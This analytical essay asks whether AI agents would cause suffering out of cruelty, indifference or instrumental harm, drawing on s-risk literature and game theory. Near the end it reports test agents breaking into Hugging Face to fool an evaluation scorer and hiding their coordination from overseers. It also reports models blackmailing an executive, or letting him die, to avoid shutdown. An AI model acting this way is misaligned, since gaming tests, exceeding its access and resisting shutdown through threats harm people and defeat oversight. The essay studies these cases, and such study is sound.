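# Would AI Systems Be Cruel? The Motives of Human Atrocity and Artificial Agents

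## The inference from human atrocity to artificial agents

The term "suffering risks", or s-risks, comes from a young field of research on the long-term future. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define them as risks of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, points out that even today's factory farming is not on that scale. Much of the writing on s-risks concerns artificial intelligence because, as DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, developers can copy an AI system far more easily than they can add human workers, such a system may come to solve problems better than people do, and it could hold to one goal for a very long time.

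An artificial agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether or not it feels anything. Its motives here are the goals and lasting preferences that guide its choices. Whether a machine could feel hatred is a separate question. A system that felt nothing but reliably chose whatever hurt a certain group most would be as dangerous to that group as a person who hated them.

### The missing premise

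When people imagine how an AI system might cause suffering on a vast scale, they often think of human examples such as death camps, purges and torture chambers.

1. Cruel motives drove much of the worst suffering that people have inflicted on one another.
2. Future AI systems will be powerful agents.
3. Therefore cruel motives may drive much of the worst suffering of the future.

The conclusion does not follow, because an agent's power determines how much harm its motives can do, but not what those motives are. The argument also needs the premise that these agents, or the people who direct them, will have cruel motives.

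The first premise has decent support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on mass violence, counts fanatical ideology among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue similarly that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed markedly cruel personalities and presided over enormous atrocities, so people like them could do it again if the past is a guide. They acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideas may explain more than personality does, and that historians may look harder for malice in a leader who did great harm.

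The tally of atrocities counts only intentional killing, so it leaves out accidental famines, and its compilers also exclude factory farming. DiGiovanni observes that, apart from corporal punishment, slaveholders mostly did not aim at the suffering they caused but permitted it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. Sotala and Gloor report the view of a writer named West that people who tolerate cruelty for convenience are generally "not evil, just lazy". If that is right, much of the worst suffering in history had no cruel motive behind it, and the first premise holds for fewer cases than it seems to.

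*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defends its focus on intended deaths on the grounds that they reveal what people want for its own sake. As technology gives agents more control over events, it argues, what they want will matter more and accidents will matter less. This seems right, but the historical record reveals human preferences, so it is a good guide to the future only if humans, or agents with similar preferences, are in charge. A reply in the essay's discussion comes close to conceding this, arguing that with superintelligent AI, everything will depend on the values of the AI systems or of the people they act for. The essay is mostly concerned with human fanatics commanding obedient machines. In that case humans would still be in charge, so the historical record could still be a guide even if the machines were not cruel themselves.

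### Four human motives

Sadism, in the broad sense, is an intrinsic preference that others suffer, whether or not one takes pleasure in it. Althaus and Baumann use a narrower sense that requires pleasure, and their example is Hitler's treatment of the men behind the 1944 attempt on his life. On his instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire while a camera recorded their deaths. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over.

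Vengeance is an intrinsic preference for harming people one sees as wrongdoers, apart from any deterrent effect. It is much more common than sadism. DiGiovanni notes that many ordinary people feel that those who break fundamental norms deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Sotala and Gloor discuss Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that kidnapped, tortured and sometimes killed members who left. Such terror also deters the remaining members from leaving, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the cruelty was vengeance and how much was deliberate deterrence. The same problem arises with nearly every real punishment.

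Ideological fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide people into good and evil camps, and are ready to use any means. In the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war to cleanse the world of "demons", and more than twenty million people died.

Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as lacking the qualities that make them human. The Nazi regime classed Jews and others as "subhuman" and built an industrial apparatus to murder them. Dehumanization is a slightly odd motive, since a person can regard someone as less than human without wishing them harm. It is usually thought to remove the inhibitions that would otherwise stop people from acting on another motive, though psychologists dispute how far perpetrators see their victims this way.

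The motives overlap in practice. Hitler's film was both revenge and entertainment, and Baumann notes that war tends to strengthen sadism, tribal hatred and the desire for retribution at the same time.

### Harm as an end, a means or a side effect

Suppose a man plays loud music at night and keeps the woman next door awake. If he likes loud music and has never thought about her, her lost sleep is incidental harm, a side effect he does not aim at. If he is trying to drive her out so that he can buy her flat cheaply, the harm is instrumental, because he means to keep her awake only to serve another goal. If he plays the music because he wants her to be miserable, he has an intrinsic preference for her suffering, which AI researchers often call a terminal preference.

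A woman whose neighbor plays loud music hears the same noise whatever his motive, but his motive determines what would end her trouble. If he merely likes music, earplugs would be enough, and he would not notice them. If he wants to pressure her into selling him her home, he would turn up the volume if he learned of the earplugs, but he would stop the day she signed the sale. If he wants her to be miserable, he would look for her new address after she moved. A useful test for any agent, human or artificial, is therefore whether it continues the harm once the harm no longer serves another goal.

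Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching a goal creates a great deal of suffering that nobody set out to cause. An AI system might run scientific simulations so detailed that they contain beings able to suffer. In agential s-risks, an agent causes harm on purpose, and Baumann's examples are sadism, tribal hatred and vengeance. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent and have no bearing on anyone's motives.

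The agential class includes more than cruelty. Baumann includes threats to bring about terrible outcomes, which one side in a war might make to force the other to yield. DiGiovanni includes conflicts among AI systems even when none of them wants harm for its own sake. Evidence that an AI system would cause suffering deliberately is therefore not by itself evidence that it would be cruel.

### Anthropomorphism and the opposite error

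One could supply the missing premise by arguing that people are cruel and that intelligent machines will presumably be like people. This is anthropomorphism, in the sense of ascribing a human trait to something non-human without evidence that it has the trait. Psychologists often use the word more neutrally. *Advocating Mindful Anthropomorphism* quotes a 2007 definition by Epley and colleagues, which covers the tendency to read humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the behaviour of nonhuman agents, whether or not the reading is correct.

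People easily make this error with language models, the text-producing systems behind today's AI assistants. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that because only people produced open-ended, meaningful language for most of history, listeners assume there is a mind behind fluent replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users then bring social expectations to the conversation. A fluent threat therefore sounds malicious, just as a fluent condolence sounds sympathetic. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, call the response automatic and unconscious even in experts. Their analysis of hundreds of thousands of research articles found that anthropomorphic vocabulary is widespread and growing in work on language models. A researcher who writes that a model "wanted revenge" may therefore be using the phrase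 only out of habit.

In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) named the opposite error anthropodenial, which he defined as blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. His essay opens with Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, mingle with the colony for minutes with her lips closed, and then spray the visitors. A strict behaviourist would deny that she intended to trick anyone and say that she repeated the act because people's shrieks had rewarded it. De Waal found it odd that hardly anyone explains human behaviour that way. Applied to machines, anthropodenial means denying a human-like trait despite evidence for it.

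*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) brings the term into the debate about language models, but it is doubtful how well it transfers. De Waal's main argument rests on kinship: if two closely related species act in the same way, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes cause the behavior. Machines share no ancestor with us. A language model is connected to people through the text it learned from, and much of the disagreement over machine cruelty is about whether that connection supports a similar inference. De Waal has critics even on animals, including Smits, who complains in *Assessing Frans de Waal’s Assessment of Animal Intelligence* that he replaces one dogma with another.

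De Waal's advice on method applies better to AI systems. He treats an animal's resemblance to humans as a source of hypotheses. An observer who suspects that a chimpanzee gives false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what would demonstrate deception and look for it. De Waal also warns against trusting appearances, since a grinning rhesus monkey looks delighted but is intimidated. The procedure would be the same for an AI system. We would expect a vengeful system to punish a wrongdoer even when doing so hinders its other goals, nobody will learn of the punishment, and it can deter no one.

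*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) criticizes the research literature for treating the attribution of minds to AI systems that lack them as the only error that matters. It argues that any sensible default must also weigh the harm of overlooking minds that exist. The same applies to motives. Someone who wrongly expects AI systems to be hateful may prepare for the wrong danger while an indifferent system does the damage, and someone who rules out vindictive systems in advance will not test for them.

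### How a language model is made

Much of the available evidence on the motives of artificial agents comes from language models, so it helps to know how developers produce one.

Developers of language models begin with an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program checks these probabilities against the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for a poor prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent. This stage, called pre-training,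 does not reward kindness or cruelty as such, but a network cannot predict how a letter from a betrayed business partner continues unless it has learned a good deal about how betrayed people write.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something people can use. Human raters, or other models that follow written guidelines, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network to predict those marks, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, the check itself can provide the score. Learning from these scores is called reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in terms of characters, or personas. A model learns to simulate many of them during pre-training, and post-training draws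 out and refines one, the Assistant. On this account, some anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants is good practice.

A language model becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal in words, carries out the commands it writes (such as searching for a page, running a program or sending a message), adds the results to its input, and prompts it for the next command. This continues until the task is finished or a person stops it. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed throughout, so whatever directs the agent's behavior comes from that training or from the text in its input.

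### Four routes from people to machines

DiGiovanni's survey contains the material for four ways in which a human motive, or something that functions like one, could reach an artificial agent.

**Similar pressures in training.** Evolution may have favoured vengefulness because others are less likely to provoke an individual who is sure to retaliate. If developers train AI systems to compete with one another, the systems could become vengeful for the same reason, even without human examples to copy. The argument depends on how closely the training resembles the conditions that shaped people. It could also point to indifference instead of vengefulness, because whatever made humans capable of empathy may, as Sotala and Gloor suggest, be absent for a superintelligence with no rivals.

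**Copying from human data.** A model that learns to predict what people write also learns how they threaten, gloat and take revenge in writing. DiGiovanni suggests that the vengeful outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 may be an example. But it is hard to tell whether such behavior reflects a disposition or a performance. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude, the company's own model, once promised to deliver snacks to staff in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude was writing as a human would, though it had no body with which to keep the promise. A threat copied from human writing is more worrying than that promise only if the system also acts on it.

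A cruel person can direct an obedient AI system to do cruel things. The motive is then the person's, and the system supplies only the competence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks this combination above AI systems that escape human control as a plausible source of the worst futures. Althaus and Baumann mention that a system could also take on some of its makers' habits, such as a readiness to make threats or an unwillingness to compromise.

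**Error in training or design.** Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system that ends up with an arbitrary wrong goal will probably be indifferent to it. But a system trained to reduce suffering already takes suffering into account in its decisions, so a fault that reversed its goal would make it seek suffering. DiGiovanni calls this a near miss. OpenAI ran into a harmless version in 2019, when a bug led a language model to maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them, as researchers intended.

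Each motive has to be considered separately for each route, because some routes are more likely to produce certain motives than others. A reversed score could produce something like sadism, but there is no obvious way for it to produce a doctrine about which people are evil. All four motives are common in human writing, so a system that copies that writing could in principle acquire any of them. A fanatic could also use an obedient system to commit atrocities even if the system had none of these motives.

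## Suffering caused by indifference

Early writing on dangerous AI mostly did not imagine a cruel machine. As Sotala and Gloor describe it, that work concerned a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field) that was indifferent to human survival and killed people as a side effect of doing something else. They extend the reasoning from death to suffering. In steps, the argument is:

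1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
2. More resources help with almost any goal.
3. Human emotions, including cruelty and compassion, are products of evolution, and a machine will not have them just because it is intelligent.
4. Some of the most efficient ways to use resources cause suffering.
5. Therefore a powerful system could cause a great deal of suffering without being cruel, because it has no compassion to stop it.

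### Goals, resources and emotions

*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, so a system could be superb at planning and use that skill to count grains of sand.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and it allows for a highly intelligent sadist as well as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to count grains of sand. An argument that AI systems would be indifferent to suffering also needs the premise that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. That premise would make indifference likely if goals were picked at random, but developers do not pick them that way.

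Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. His example is a chess-playing robot. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from extra money for chess books and tutors, so it develops the subgoal of acquiring more of both, even though nobody gave it a desire for money. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states the general point that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because these are useful for many purposes.

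*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) argues that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. The inference is hard to fault, but more resources do not always help. A system that only has to beat a beginner in one game gains nothing from another data center. Even when more resources would help, taking them from people may lose the system more than it gains if those people can fight back. The premise that more resources help is therefore most plausible for open-ended goals, and for systems so strong that they don't need to bargain.

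Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that an AI is unlikely to have emotions such as resentment unless its programmers build them in. Resentment requires complex machinery for registering an injury, remembering who caused it and sustaining the urge to hit back until there is a chance to do so. Natural selection built that machinery in our ancestors over a very long time because it helped them survive and reproduce.

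Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrates the assumption that nonhuman minds would share human desires with old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that any mind would notice, without asking why a creature with a separate evolutionary history would be attracted to her. The chapter is also the source of the much-repeated line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", which goes on to say that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else.

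The premise is less secure than it was in 2008, because developers now train language models on human writing, which may give the models human emotional habits.

### How an indifferent system could create suffering

A system that killed everyone for their atoms would leave nobody to suffer afterwards. Its indifference could cause further suffering only if there were other victims, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that the system might create them.

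An indifferent AI might, for example, build large numbers of worker robots or software agents. Evolution arrived at pain as a way to guide behavior in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way. The AI would make its workers feel pain if that were the most efficient way to get them to do what it wanted. It might also leave out pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses (fear makes an animal flee), while positive ones lead it to play and explore, which builds its skills and resources over time. A system that wants its workers to stay in their roles would have much less use for positive emotions than for negative ones.

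All of this depends on pain being efficient, and it may not be. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", guided by differences between more and less pleasant states without ever suffering. Bostrom worried in a 2014 book that anxious or unhappy minds could turn out to be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects software copies of human brains to work most of the time and generally be happy. But Sotala and Gloor point out that even Hanson's hopeful forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. An indifferent designer would have no other reason to make minds happy.

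Research is another possible source of suffering. Suppose a system plans to spread to other stars and wants to know how likely it is to meet other civilizations. Sotala and Gloor give this as one reason a system might simulate the evolution of life. The system simulates the history of an Earth-like planet from the first cells and records whether an intelligent species appears. One run provides very little evidence, so the system runs more simulations.

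Suppose intelligence appears in one history out of a thousand (an invented figure). If *p* is that share and *n* is the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)). The system needs about 100,000 runs to bring the error down to 10 per cent, and about 400,000 to bring it down to 5 per cent.

In many of those histories, animals starve, fall ill and eat one another for hundreds of millions of years. If the simulation is detailed enough for them to feel it, the system has recreated the suffering of a planet's wildlife tens of thousands of times or more to estimate one number. It would run four times as many histories to halve the error. It weighs the value of a better estimate against the computing required, without considering the animals' pain.

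The system also does not aim to cause pain. If it found a formula that gave the same estimate with less computation, it would stop the simulations. Even a slight aversion to suffering might lead it to accept a rougher estimate or look for a way to model the animals' behavior without their feelings.

Nobody knows how detailed a simulation has to be before anything in it can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent system is to run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires a specific feature, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes, suffering would be less common.

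A system could cause such suffering without being completely indifferent. It might care about humans but give no weight to other minds, or care about all suffering but still accept a great deal of it. Sotala and Gloor imagine a system that tries to maximize happiness minus suffering and takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Such a system might build colonizing robots that suffer, because designing ones that do not would take longer.

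People have made similar trade-offs for worse reasons. In Victorian London, some opponents of anesthesia in childbirth thought it more important to prevent the "improper" dreams it might cause than to prevent the pain.

### Factory farming

Factory farming is a clear human case of mass suffering without hatred. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Few of those who run factory farms or buy from them hate chickens. Farmers crowd the birds together because crowding makes meat cheap. If meat grown from cell cultures became cheaper still, the same desire for efficiency could end the practice, whereas someone who hated chickens would want to keep them caged even if nobody bought the meat.

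However, people do have some compassion for animals. Many countries have animal welfare laws, and some shoppers pay more for eggs from hens that can go outdoors. An AI system with no compassion would lack even this restraint, so it could cause more suffering than the farms do.

An indifferent agent could also cause less suffering, if that happened to be more efficient. Industrial machinery reduced the demand for slaves and forced labor, which Sotala and Gloor, drawing on West, cite as one reason for optimism. West concedes that the same desire for efficiency could also lead to simulated game worlds filled with characters able to suffer. Whether an indifferent agent causes suffering depends on which methods are most efficient for its purposes, and that can change with new technology.

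### Why Pinker and LeCun draw the opposite conclusion

The psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks that people wrongly project human motives onto machines, but he concludes that AI is safe. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he complained that AI dystopias project an alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He thinks engineers could build a system that solves problems without that desire.

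Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, made much the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that AI systems never had to compete for survival, so they did not develop the instincts that lead animals to dominate one another.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, but he disagrees that a system must want to dominate in order to do harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

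LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker similarly finds it absurd that people would be clever enough to build an all-powerful system and then hand it control without testing it, or that the system would be brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant.

So the two camps disagree on the premise that a capable system will do harm in pursuit of its goals unless its developers give it some regard for people, and that they may well fail to do so. Pinker and LeCun expect ordinary engineering to solve this problem. That is a belief about developers, and one can reject it without attributing human emotions to machines.

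Pinker's point about misunderstanding is the weaker part of the reply. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a system can know exactly what people meant and still not act on it, just as a burglar knows that the owners want to keep their silver and steals it anyway. LeCun's point about safeguards is harder to settle by argument, because it depends on how well the safeguards work in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

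In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Investigators from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

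Early reports gave the motive as simple cheating. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the agents were after hidden answers to the test. But METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and that they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

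Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face or its staff. One important coordinating agent hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. We would expect this if the harm served another goal, but METR cautions that the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

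In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said the model "wasn't malicious" and was only doing what it was optimized to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told the magazine that "rogue" is a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals.

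The case is evidence against Pinker's picture of a machine too dim to know what people meant. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognized the attack was outside the intended scope of its task. The agent noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

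It is also awkward for LeCun, since a leading developer's safeguards failed. He could fairly answer that these were engineering faults, which engineers can correct. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test did not appear to be well isolated or well monitored. The damage Hugging Face had disclosed by then was limited to some credentials and internal datasets.

"Indifference" does not describe the agents perfectly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they often helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks, and that some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. She had not expected this. Axios describes an agent that did not delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using access it should not have had. These agents cared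 somewhat about other agents, and at least one cared somewhat about the harm it might do outside the group, but not enough to keep them out of the company's systems.

An attack on a company's computers is also far less serious than mass suffering. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyze more than a thousand very long records. Cotra considers the agents' motives far more concerning than those in earlier publicly documented incidents, despite the apparent lack of malice.

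### Whether intended harm will come to dominate

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that natural and accidental harms dominate today but argues that intended harm will plausibly overtake them as technology gives agents more control over events. As evidence, it cites the sharp fall in deaths from starvation and infectious disease since 1800.

Greater control removes only the side effects that someone wants to remove. People fought smallpox because they did not want to die of it. Over the same two centuries, technology also made factory farming possible. Farmers and consumers can foresee its effects on animals, but they continue because they give those effects little weight. An indifferent superintelligence with perfect control over its surroundings would have no accidents, but it would still run its 400,000 simulations if it wanted the more precise estimate.

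A better argument for the essay's conclusion starts from West's point about efficiency. As technology improves, an agent has more ways to reach any given goal, and the most efficient one is more likely to be painless. Incidental suffering would then tend to disappear even if no one were compassionate. Suffering that an agent wants for its own sake would not, because no painless method could produce it. How far this argument goes depends on whether painless minds can do everything that suffering minds can do just as efficiently. Pearce is hopeful that they can, while Bostrom was worried that they might not.

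### Likelihood and severity

The claim that AI-caused suffering would come *mainly* from indifference could mean that indifferent AI systems are more likely than cruel ones to cause a catastrophe, or that they account for more of the suffering we should expect. Either could be true without the other.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an indifferent agent causes a catastrophe and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cruel one does, but the cruel agent would cause 1,000 times as much suffering. If the indifferent agent's catastrophe causes 1 unit of suffering, its expected suffering is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units, and the cruel agent's is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit. Cruelty therefore contributes ten times as much expected suffering, although it is 100 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

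All these numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the two probabilities stay the same, the share of expected suffering due to cruelty changes with the multiplier as follows.

| Suffering from a cruel agent (indifferent agent = 1) | Expected suffering from cruelty | Expected suffering from indifference | Share due to cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
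| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

Cruelty contributes more when the multiplier exceeds the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 100 here. If the chance of a cruel agent were one in a million, cruelty would account for only about 1 per cent of the total, even with a multiplier of 1,000.

The main argument for a large multiplier is that the two kinds of agent would use their resources differently. An indifferent agent's workers would suffer only as much as the work required, and its simulated animals would have some good days. An agent that wanted suffering would have reason to take away the good days, keep its victims alive and continue indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor discuss a scenario from the researcher Carl Shulman in which civilizations build computing matter that produces as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. This could plausibly be thousands of times worse than the same amount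 of matter doing ordinary work. But the machine is imaginary, and nobody has measured anything like it.

The historical evidence for this is weak. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, and the ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths. A few extreme events can therefore dominate a total, but these figures can't be used to compare cruelty with indifference because they cover only intentional killing.

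Indifference may be the larger cause of suffering if we include factory farming. The 68 billion animals slaughtered in 2012 are about 250 times the number of people killed in all 116 episodes. Even if each animal counted as a hundredth of a person, the total for one year of farming would be larger than the total for two centuries of mass killing. Deaths are a poor measure of suffering, and people disagree about how much a chicken can suffer, but the figures show how harm from indifference can grow with an economy. Harm from cruelty is more limited because cruel people usually want to hurt particular victims.

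For the same reason, we cannot choose the probability and the multiplier separately. A multiplier of 1,000 might apply to an agent that wants as much suffering as possible and spends most of its resources producing it, but not to one that wants to punish a single enemy, or that occasionally enjoys cruelty and mostly does other things. If the chance of an agent with any cruel motive is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an agent with the large multiplier must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

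## Deliberate harm used as a means

An agent that has no wish for anyone to suffer may still find their suffering useful. A kidnapper who sends a family a recording of their son screaming wants the ransom. He intends to terrify them because terror will make them pay, but he would happily take the money without terrifying anyone.

Harm is instrumental when someone inflicts it to get something else, as when a man plays loud music to drive out a neighbor whose flat he wants. A kidnapper needs his victims to be afraid, whereas a factory farmer would lose nothing if his chickens stopped suffering.

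Some instrumental harm does not depend on suffering. A thief who knocks out a guard only needs him out of the way. But threats, torture for information and punishment meant to deter all rely on suffering, so more of it may make them more effective. An agent that uses suffering this way could cause a great deal of it without valuing it for its own sake.

### Why an agent without malice would threaten something terrible

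Suppose a threatener demands something worth *G* to it and has committed itself in advance, so it cannot back down. The victim complies with probability *p*, in which case the threatener gains *G*. If the victim refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and loses *c*, which covers effort, resources and the risk of retaliation.

The threatener's expected gain from committing to the threat is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* exceeds *c* / (*G* + *c*). With *G* = 10 and *c* = 2, *p* must exceed 1/6.

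The formula has no term for the victim's suffering. For a given demand, suffering matters only because people are more likely to give in to a more frightening threat. If *p* is 0.5, the threatener expects to gain 4. If a more frightening threat raised *p* to 0.8, the expected gain would be 7.6. It would still be 7 if the threatener lost 5 instead of 2 by carrying out the worse threat. Even an agent without malice therefore has reason to look for what its victim fears most.

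A compassionate threatener would have a higher *c* than an indifferent one, because it would also count the victim's suffering as a loss. If it minded that suffering as much as losing 38 units, *c* would rise to 40, and the threat would be worth making only if *p* exceeded 0.8.

A threat can also be worth making even if it usually fails. If *p* is slightly above 1/6, victims refuse nearly five times in six, so the threatener carries out most of its threats but still gains on average.

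### When threateners carry out their threats

The formula takes *p* as given, but a victim decides whether to comply partly by judging whether the threatener will carry out the threat. Clifton's research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treats carrying out a threat as a failure of cooperation because it leaves both sides worse off. In one of his examples, the victim loses 5 and the threatener gains 5 if the victim gives in, whereas the victim loses 10 and the threatener loses 2 if the threat is carried out.

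Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat cannot change that decision and only lowers the threatener's payoff by 2. A rational threatener would therefore not carry it out. A rational target would foresee this and refuse, so the threat would not be worth making. On this reasoning, nobody would ever carry out a one-off threat.

Clifton gives several reasons why it can happen anyway. A threatener that will face many targets may carry out one threat to make the next believable. People also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even though a small share is better than none. AI systems trained alongside other agents might develop similar habits.

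A threatener can also remove its own option of backing down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. AI systems might be unusually good at such commitments if they can modify themselves and let others inspect how they work. But Clifton notes that they lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, that can make a human threat credible.

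The target can also commit to never giving in, which deters any threatener that knows about the commitment. But both sides may commit before either learns what the other has done, since each has a reason to hurry. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. If both choose at random, with odds such that neither could do better by changing strategy alone, each goes straight one time in ten. They therefore crash in one game out of a hundred, although neither wants to, and that rate would be frightening if a crash stood for carrying out a threat to torture millions.

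Greater transparency could help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country watching its rival closely may detect a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, but also that a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

Commitment also makes motives harder to identify. An agent that has committed itself to punishing a refusal will do so even when the punishment no longer serves any purpose, which looks just like vengeance. But beforehand, the agent wanted the victim to comply, and it would not have made the threat if it had known the victim would refuse.

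### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study tested whether 16 language models from several developers would make a threat of this kind (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Palat describes the main scenario in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The model had access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and read that the company was going to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions.

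Most of the leading models threatened to expose him. Nolan reports rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the models could send messages without human approval.

In the threat model's terms, *G* was the model's continued operation, and *c* was close to zero because sending an email takes almost no effort and the company was about to shut the model down anyway. Even a small chance of compliance therefore made a threat worthwhile. The researchers wrote that the models "calculated it as the optimal path", which suggests the models used harm as a means. We cannot tell from the rates alone whether any of them would also have exposed the affair with nothing to gain.

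In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Nolan reports that a majority were willing to let him die when they faced replacement and their goal also conflicted with his plans. His death removed an obstacle rather than serving as a threat, and his suffering was of no use to the model. This is evidence that the models would do grave harm for a goal, but not that they wanted anyone to suffer.

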